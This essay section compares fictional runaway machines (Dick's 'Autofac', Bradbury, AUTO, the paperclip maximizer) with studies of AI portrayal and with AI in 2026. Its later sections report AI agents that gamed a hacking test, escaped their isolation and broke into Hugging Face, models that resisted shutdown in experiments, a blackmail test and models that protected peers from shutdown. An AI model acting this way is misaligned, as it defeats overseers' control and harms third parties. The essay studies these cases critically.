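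Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when their way of life is threatened. In Kulveit's paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each change makes the next one worse, and society moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects organized resistance and serious conflict, perhaps well before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail, and thereby cause it to fail.

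Christiano and Critch both include opposition in their scenarios. Christiano expects populist movements and countries that try to stop, but the countries that slow down fall behind their rivals. Some of Critch's characters ask for a shutdown, but governments won't risk a civil war. Both scenarios can therefore happen even if people object. Jedlička argues only that resistance would open up more possible futures, and some of those could include a war. His point still makes any single forecast less certain.

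### Could the AI warn people?

People in these scenarios could ask a very capable AI whether they were losing control and what to do about it, provided the AI really served them. This is a strong objection to the slowest scenarios, in which people don't realize what is happening for years. It is weaker against the production web, whose victims eventually understand their situation but can't act on it. A warning would have to come while people could still change course, and many would have to act together.

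The discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes a similar disagreement. One participant calls the current technical plans necessary but insufficient, because even if they succeeded, nobody would know what to do next. Another replies that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment. A corrigible AI helps people correct it, including by letting them switch it off. Corrigibility would remove the machines' resistance, but people would still have to agree to switch them off, and a country that did so alone might fall behind its rivals.

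*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether this is a separate danger. Its author accepts that AI might escape human control, or that a few people might use it to dominate everyone else, but guesses that well-aligned AI is only a tenth as likely as either to disempower all people. In the second case, the economy would still produce for the few people in control.

The same author asks why handing decisions to AI should be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these ways. Bradbury's house and Dick's autofacs are poor evidence against this, since neither could understand what people wanted from it. But if Christiano is right about those 100 billion employees, people would have to be sure that the AI was aligned before handing decisions to it, because they couldn't reverse that.

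## How rare these stories are and whom they have influenced

In Paul Christiano's slower scenario and Andrew Critch's production web, economies push people aside without any machine hating them. Films, by contrast, have cast AI as a threat for decades, often as a bad guy who wants to take over the world, according to DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). If most fiction does this, stories such as "Autofac" are exceptions. Several researchers have counted or classified portrayals of AI, but they have mostly recorded whether a machine is good or bad for people, not whether it means harm.

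### Hopes, fears, friends and foes

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four hopes, each linked to a fear by the issue of control. People hope AI will help them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will no longer need one another. They hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will turn against them.

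Only the last fear, which Cave and Dihal call "uprising", suggests a hostile machine. The passengers in *WALL-E* fit two of the others, since they have no work and talk to their neighbors through screens. Cave and Dihal cite that film, "The Machine Stops" and "With Folded Hands", so they didn't overlook such stories. But their categories describe human hopes and fears, not the machine's goals, so they can't show how many of the 300 works have a machine without malice. "Autofac" is especially hard to place because the settlers have lost control of the factories, but the factories haven't turned against them and still treat them as customers.

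In the summary of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explains why imagined machines are so unpredictable. To fulfill people's hopes, they would need humanlike qualities, which would also give them the autonomy to refuse. This explains robot rebellions well, but Dick's factories cause the opposite problem, because they won't stop fulfilling a wish people had during the war.

Other studies sort machines more crudely. The newsletter article *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, trained a model to find AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them mainly as friends or foes. It found AI in nearly 15 percent of this decade's mainstream films. AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, would presumably count as a foe, although it hates nobody. The model might also miss films in which the danger isn't a character.

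*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall moments when a robot or AI made a decision in 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books, and to write alternatives to what it did. People voted on the answers to a sample of 51 questions, and the fictional machines' decisions agreed with their votes only 21.2 percent of the time. The score measures whether people approve of a decision, not the motive behind it, so the paperclip maximizer fails in the same way as the murderous HAL 9000. The low score is therefore not clear support for the claim about villains.

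This method also turns every machine into a decision-maker. The benchmark's paperclip maximizer must choose what to do, and one of the answers that people approved is to halt and ask its creators for clarification. The stove in Bradbury's house never faces such a choice. The language model is also unreliable about motives. In its version of *The Terminator*, the defense network Skynet launches a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues point out that Skynet actually attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

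### The words in 113 film synopses

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) has a category that could include harm without a villain. The researchers searched the film database IMDb for robots and artificial intelligence and selected 113 films. They then ran 565 pages of synopses through software that groups passages by the words they share. The software sorted 73 percent of the text into six classes, which the researchers named.

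| Class | Share of sorted text | Typical films |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | *The Terminator*, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22% | *Star Wars* |
| Relationship | 17% | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14% | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
| Rule | 12% | *The Matrix*, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8% | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *WarGames* |

The antagonist class is the largest, but it covers only a little over a quarter of the sorted text. These are shares of text, not of films, so films with longer synopses count for more. Typical words in the antagonist class include "gun", "truck", "door" and "window", which indicate a chase or a fight, whatever the machine's goal is.

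Peiro and colleagues also arranged the classes along two scales, one from individuals to systems and the other from benefit to harm. A network like Dick's would belong in the "system against humanity" corner. But the study doesn't separate systems that intend harm from those that don't. The institution class, for example, includes both *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer almost starts a nuclear war because it is trying to win a game, and *2001*, in which HAL deliberately kills astronauts. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about a machine like the one in *WarGames*.

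Studies of a few famous films can show what large audiences have seen, but not how common a plot is. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, for example, Valdivia Alonso (2026) chose nine films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each and linked the dystopian live-action ones to pessimism about technology.

### Stories that a search for AI would miss

The choice of works affects the result as much as the categories do. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a book by Nadine Hammele on AI in films. A 2020 search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb returned 735 results, more than six times as many as Peiro and colleagues analyzed. Hammele considered only Western feature films and used a narrow definition of AI that left out cyborgs, alien robots and other artificial beings. Her criteria would exclude the Uzbekfilm short based on "There Will Come Soft Rains".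 Even a broader definition of AI might not include a house that runs on timers or a cloud of metal flies.

*The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry on automation includes many stories of this kind. It mentions about 50 works of fiction, nearly all in print, and in at least eight of them machines harm people or outlive them without hating them. These include "The Machine Stops", "With Folded Hands", "Second Variety", "The Midas Plague", "Autofac", *The Invincible*, and two stories by the future editor John W. Campbell, "Twilight" (1934) and "Night" (1935), in which machines outlive their builders on a dying Earth.

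Eight in 50 is about one in six, but this isn't a rate for science fiction as a whole, because the entry covers only works about automation. It also leaves out Bradbury's story about the house, Dick's "The Gun" and Pohl's "The Waging of the Peace". Some of the stories may reflect the taste of one editor, Horace Gold. The entry groups "The Midas Plague" with Robert Sheckley's "The Laxian Key" as stories about the dangers of automation. *Galaxy*, which Gold edited, printed both in 1954 and "Autofac" a year later.

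Writers have returned to mindless failure for more than a century, and the evidence gives little support to the claim that it is rare in print. It may well be rarer on screen. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (December 2018) suggests some reasons. Film and television need characters with bodies for actors to play, audiences respond to conflict, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. The Royal Society report does describe bodiless AI as a notable sub-genre, which includes "The Machine Stops" but also the benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's novels.

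That report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, concentrates on the English-speaking West, and isn't presented as a systematic review. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report's findings, contrasts the West's aggressive Terminator with Japanese fiction, where AI is more often a friend or tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. A preference for AI villains may therefore be partly Western.

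To find out how rare mindless failure is, researchers would have to record what each machine is trying to do and whether harming people is part of its aim. None of these studies did. Researchers would also need a rule for cases such as AUTO, which attacks people deliberately but only to carry out an order.

### Do stories make people afraid?

A second claim is that fiction shapes what people fear. The Royal Society offers a plausible explanation of how it could. Most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on the products they have used and the stories they have heard. British news outlets strengthen the link between AI and fiction by illustrating articles about AI safety with pictures of the Terminator.

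Surveys can show whether people's beliefs resemble the stories, but a resemblance doesn't show that the stories came first. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, asked the British public what they thought AI was and how far they agreed with utopian and dystopian accounts of it. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, used focus groups and an online survey to study what Americans know about AI.

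An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose 500 people in a town of 1,000 fear AI, and no film has changed anyone's mind about it. People who fear AI like robot films more, so 300 of them watch such films, compared with 200 of the other 500. A survey would find that 60 percent of viewers fear AI, compared with 40 percent of nonviewers. The films would seem to have raised fear by 20 percentage points, even though they had no effect.

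Peiro and colleagues point out that social values also shape films, so influence can run in both directions. People may also get their fears from sources other than films. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's argument that experts significantly influence how the public sees the risks of AI.

A before-and-after survey comes closer to measuring cause and effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a nonfiction book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Before and after it, 89 people estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate rose from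 50 to 70 percent. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of only two or three people.

Newcomers changed their minds most, with 60 percent of people who knew little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, so other people might react differently. A survey taken on the day can't show whether the change lasted. Most importantly, the event presented an argument rather than a story, so it doesn't show how a film or novel would affect people.

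A better test of fiction's influence would randomly assign some people to read "Autofac" and others to read an unrelated story, then ask both groups the same questions that day and again months later. The questions would have to cover different kinds of danger. A reader might become less afraid of killer robots and more afraid of factories that nobody can instruct, and a single score for AI risk might not show either change.

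Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* suggests that if fiction trains people to expect the worst from AI, they will get it. It cites an experiment in which a chatbot continuing a story wrote more literary prose when given more refined prompts, but this isn't evidence that pessimistic fiction makes AI dangerous. Fear can also be useful. At one of the Royal Society's workshops, some participants said that fears about nuclear power had helped make safety a priority for the people who worked on it.

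### What researchers read and what they cite

Some AI researchers say that fiction matters to their work. In *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: the choice of research topics, the choice of career, the formation of communities, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and ideas about future societies. The study was a pilot and relied on the researchers' memories of their reading.

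Archives can provide evidence of influence that doesn't depend on memory. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to trace how literature influenced his life and work. Showing that "Autofac" or "The Midas Plague" influenced AI safety would take similar evidence. A researcher would need to have read the story before having the idea, and the idea should draw on something specific in the story.

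Wiener's use of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" meets part of this standard, because he takes a specific point from it about knowing in time how to stop a machine. But he was an expert on feedback and fast machines, so he might have reached the same conclusion without Goethe.

The connection between "Autofac" and the paperclip maximizer is weaker. Both involve production that people can't stop, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom took the idea from Dick. Likewise, the economist Robert Theobald, whose forecast matched the plot of "The Midas Plague", might have read Pohl's story or thought of the same future himself.

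Citations of these stories are much easier to find than evidence that they influenced anyone. doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that AI research papers have mentioned fictional robots many times, most often in a utopian context. A researcher may add such a reference after finishing the work, to help readers understand it. The roboticist Robin Murphy compares "Autofac" with a General Motors plant to explain automation, but her comparison doesn't show that the story influenced the people who built the plant.

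Some better-documented influences involve nonfiction, such as K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which drew Richard Smalley to nanotechnology. Researchers have also influenced fiction, such as *Universal Paperclips*.

Fiction can reach AI through training data as well as through researchers. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) argues that more diverse stories could influence research and the language and data behind AI systems. *SciFi-Benchmark* shows one way this can happen. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model turn the dilemmas it recalled from fiction into more than 13,000 rules, then combined some of them into "constitutions", lists of principles that a model receives with its instructions. The model's choices agreed with people's votes 79.4 percent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 percent with one. The rules helped on this test, but the result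 doesn't show that fiction is a better source of rules than anything else.

The researchers noticed that some of the rules were biased toward conflict. One, based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". That rule addresses the fear of a robot rebellion, but it wouldn't stop Dick's factories, which never attack a person, from using up the planet's minerals.

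## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they compare with AI in 2026

The machines in these stories fail in different ways. An off switch might have saved the remaining minerals in "Autofac", but it would change little in "The Midas Plague", where the Ration Board can already give the robots new orders. The tables compare nine of the main cases, first by what each machine pursues and takes, then by what keeps it going and who might have stopped it.

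| Case | Objective | Stop condition | Has the purpose lapsed? | Resource capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury's house | Keep a family's timetable | None | Yes, the family is dead | None |
| Pohl's robot economy | Make goods and get them used | None | Partly, since people have more than enough | People's time |
| Dick's autofacs | Supply the settlements | People make the same goods themselves | The wartime mandate has, the need hasn't | Minerals |
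| Dick's claws | Kill enemy soldiers | None | Nearly, with few soldiers left | None shown |
| Grey goo | Copy itself | No material left | It never had one | Living things |
| Faro's robots | Fight, refuel and multiply | An owner's order, which they ignore | Yes, they no longer serve their owner | Living things |
| AUTO | Keep the ship away from Earth | None | Yes, once plants can grow | None |
| The paperclip game's AI | Make paperclips | No matter left | Yes, once the buyers are gone | Everything |
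| Critch's production web | Good business results | None | Only late, when it stops serving people | Farmland, water, oxygen |

| Case | Replication | Defenses | Who could have stopped it | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury's house | None | Locks, shutters, fire pumps | The family | It burns down |
| Pohl's robot economy | Not shown | None | The Ration Board | Robots become the consumers |
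| Dick's autofacs | Seeds that grow into factories | Fences, repair teams | The Institute, before the war cut it off | The factories fight, and seeds spread |
| Dick's claws | Factories build and redesign them | Lead linings, disguise | Perhaps the first designers | One leaves for the Moon Base |
| Grey goo | Repeated doubling | Small size, toughness | Its makers, by not building it | Hypothetical |
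| Faro's robots | They build more robots | Encrypted controls | The company, with a back door | They strip the Earth before GAIA stops them |
| AUTO | None | Lies, locks, force | Forthright or a captain | The captain switches it off |
| The paperclip game's AI | Probes copy themselves | HypnoDrones | Its supervisors, early on | It turns itself into clips |
| Critch's production web | Firms build more factories | People's dependence on it | Governments acting together, early on | People can't survive |

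The purpose has clearly lapsed in only four of the nine cases, and a lapse does little physical damage by itself. The house and AUTO carry on after their purpose has gone, but neither uses up anything people need to live. The five machines that consume minerals, living things or farmland can all expand their own equipment. The claws also multiply, and they kill, but there is no sign that they are exhausting materials.

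Someone could also have stopped most of the machines, though often only early on. By the time the trouble is obvious, that person has died, lost the necessary knowledge or come to depend on the machine. The Ration Board and the Axiom's captain still have a working control at the end, but only the captain uses his to stop the machine.

### One remedy for every machine

One safeguard would be to make each machine stop after 30 days unless a living person renewed its instructions. This would work well for Bradbury's house, which gets no feedback on whether anyone is alive. It would also help with AUTO, whose order has no expiry date, if the decision then returned to the captain.

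Requiring instructions to be renewed every month would not help Pohl's economy. The Ration Board already knows about the glut but isn't willing to cut production, so it would renew them each time. The paperclip game's supervisors would probably renew theirs too, because the machine has just cured cancer and given them money.

Dick's network is a harder case. It stops only if goods are produced outside it, which it prevents by holding the equipment. With a 30-day limit, the settlers could shut the network down by doing nothing, but they would then have no milk. The rule would also have to give them the machinery and let them renew the instructions in ordinary speech, since nobody knows the old signals.

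Thirty days is too long for replicators. Those in Drexler's example double in number every 1,000 seconds, and Faro's robots could build many more of themselves in a month. The broadcast architecture proposed for nanotechnology applies the same idea with almost no delay, because copying stops when the signal stops. Governments could let the production web's permission expire, but people would lose the food and goods they had come to rely on.

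### Optimizers and routines

An *optimizer* searches for the action that does best by some measure. A machine that follows a routine carries out its next step whether or not it achieves anything. One way to tell them apart is to block the usual route and see whether the machine finds another.

The truck in "Autofac" that keeps dumping the same load follows a routine, but the Chicago factory replaces its breached fence with a better one, which suggests that an optimizer directs the trucks. O'Neill calls the factories "raw material-tropic", as if they grew toward ore the way a plant grows toward light. The comparison fits routine behavior but not the improved fence, because a plant doesn't redesign itself after being cut back.

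Bradbury's house follows routines throughout. Even the foam it uses against the fire when the water runs out was installed in advance by its builders. Grey goo and each of Lem's flies also follow routines, although the flies are the product of an extensive evolutionary search. The early claws follow a simple rule, while the factories that build them optimize the design. Tasso, a later model, can plan for herself, and she tricks a soldier into telling her the way to the Moon Base.

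AUTO follows a routine for almost seven centuries and starts to optimize when a plant threatens its order. The paperclip game's AI optimizes from the beginning. In the production web, each firm seeks better business results, but nobody chooses the result for the world as a whole.

People can often learn a machine's routine and work around it. Dick's explorers discover that the gun does not fire at anyone on the ground, so they walk up to it with crowbars. An optimizer may search for a way to stop them. The fictional optimizers are therefore better guides to current AI agents, which can try many approaches when the first one fails.

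### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can carry out long tasks by using software and checking the results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the attack at OpenAI over six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning the agents wrote while working.

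OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and obtain a code as proof. Wijk and colleagues give an estimate that this was impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. Most also hoped to find solutions or other agents' work, but about 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer.

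The agents had worked out how to produce the required codes roughly two days before the attack. They didn't submit them, because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject any code they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the codes alone would have earned full marks. Like Wiener's bottle manufacturer, the agents went on partly because they didn't know they already had enough.

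The score was a proxy for hacking skill. A faked pass would have met the scorer's criteria, but OpenAI would have learned nothing about that skill from it. Similarly, Morey Fry's robots satisfy the inspectors by wearing out clothes nobody needs. Impossible tasks made the problem worse because the agents, like the settlers in "Autofac", faced a condition they couldn't meet by the approved route.

Each agent had a budget that would eventually end its run, a limit that Forthright's order to AUTO lacked. But ending one run, or erasing one message board, didn't end the project. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. OpenAI had also erased an earlier board on July 6, and agents in the next round of tests were communicating again by July 8.

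Some agents risked their own runs to get information for the others. One with a large budget left reasoned that a "sacrifice" was rational because its chance of success was probably already near zero. This is closer to the end of *Universal Paperclips*, where the AI turns itself into clips, than to the familiar story of a machine that clings to life. Unlike that AI, the agents often wrote about helping other agents whose success would do nothing for their own scores. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

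The agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

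Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People and ordinary computer controls could still stop this swarm, unlike Faro's.

The account of motives is less certain than the account of events. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they identified in the attack, to sort through the records. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't have time to check closely how it had classified the 100 agents. They did not investigate how training had produced the behavior.

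### Would the models let people switch them off?

The attack is a poor guide to how a model responds when told to shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had tested this more directly in 2025, in an experiment Thorstad describes. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

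Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The models had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to let the shutdown happen, and it was unclear which took priority. When the team clarified this and explained how to comply, three models stopped resisting entirely, even when told that a newer model would replace them.

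The DeepMind team also tried asking for shutdown only after the task was complete, and again the models complied. They showed no other reason to stay on once the work was done. The settlers in "Autofac" can't run an equivalent test because they can't end the need for the network's work.

This is good evidence against a survival instinct in that experiment. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, since the models that resisted apparently did so to finish a task, like the robot sent for milk. The tests suggest that a clear instruction can outweigh that reason to resist, but they don't show whether it still will when models work for longer and meet situations their instructions don't cover.

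A perfect test result can also hide rare failures. The DeepMind team ran 1,000 trials with one model and its clarified instructions. If a model complies in all 1,000, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, about 60 of 20,000 agents would resist.

Thorstad is cautious about drawing larger conclusions from the experiment, because it used a single task in which carrying on would do no serious harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. He also discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails saying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that such results show resistance in some situations, but not that future systems will resist when the result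 would be a catastrophe.

The wording of prompts may explain other worrying results. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal. Businesses rarely stress a goal's importance in their prompts.

But this explanation fits less well with a later study, also reported by Fortune, in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a good history with the other model, it disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials. Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts hadn't emphasized completing a task. They could still have been unclear in other ways, but an unfinished task is a less obvious reason for a model to protect another model than to protect itself.

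Some researchers also want more than a machine that lets people switch it off. In 2015, as Thorstad recounts, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. The representative in "Autofac" does well on honesty because it tells the settlers what would end production. AUTO fails on both correction and honesty. None of the machines in the tables repairs a switch that people could use against it.

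### Where the fiction misleads

Dick's settlers need a nonsense word, "pizzled", to get the factory's attention. People can use ordinary language with a current language model, which could ask what "pizzled" meant, suspect a trick and discuss whether production should end. In the 2025 tests, a plain sentence made o3 and GPT-5 comply almost every time.

Many of the older plots depend on something the machine can't understand, such as the death of its owners. The agents in July understood the objection to what they were doing and often stated it themselves. In this they were closer to AUTO, which understands the captain's argument and calls it irrelevant. But AUTO was enforcing an order, while the agents had been told to use only the specified weakness and broke that rule to pass the test.

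The machines in the fiction are also far more physically independent than today's. The autofacs mine their own ore and repair themselves, Lem's flies run on sunlight, and WALL-E takes spare parts from broken robots. Current AI systems need people to build their chips, supply their electricity and repair their data centers, and software agents stop when the computers running them stop. Even factories designed to operate in the dark often need workers to remove finished parts.

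That dependence protects people only while they are able and willing to withdraw their help, which is why "Gradual Disempowerment" warns of an economy that no longer needs human workers. It also helps only if people notice the problem in time. Dick's settlers have had five years to study the network, and AUTO's passengers have had centuries. The agents went from their first message on the main board to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days. Understanding the attack took much longer, as Wiener had expected with fast machines. The investigators had so many records to read that they needed another AI to help them find out what had happened.
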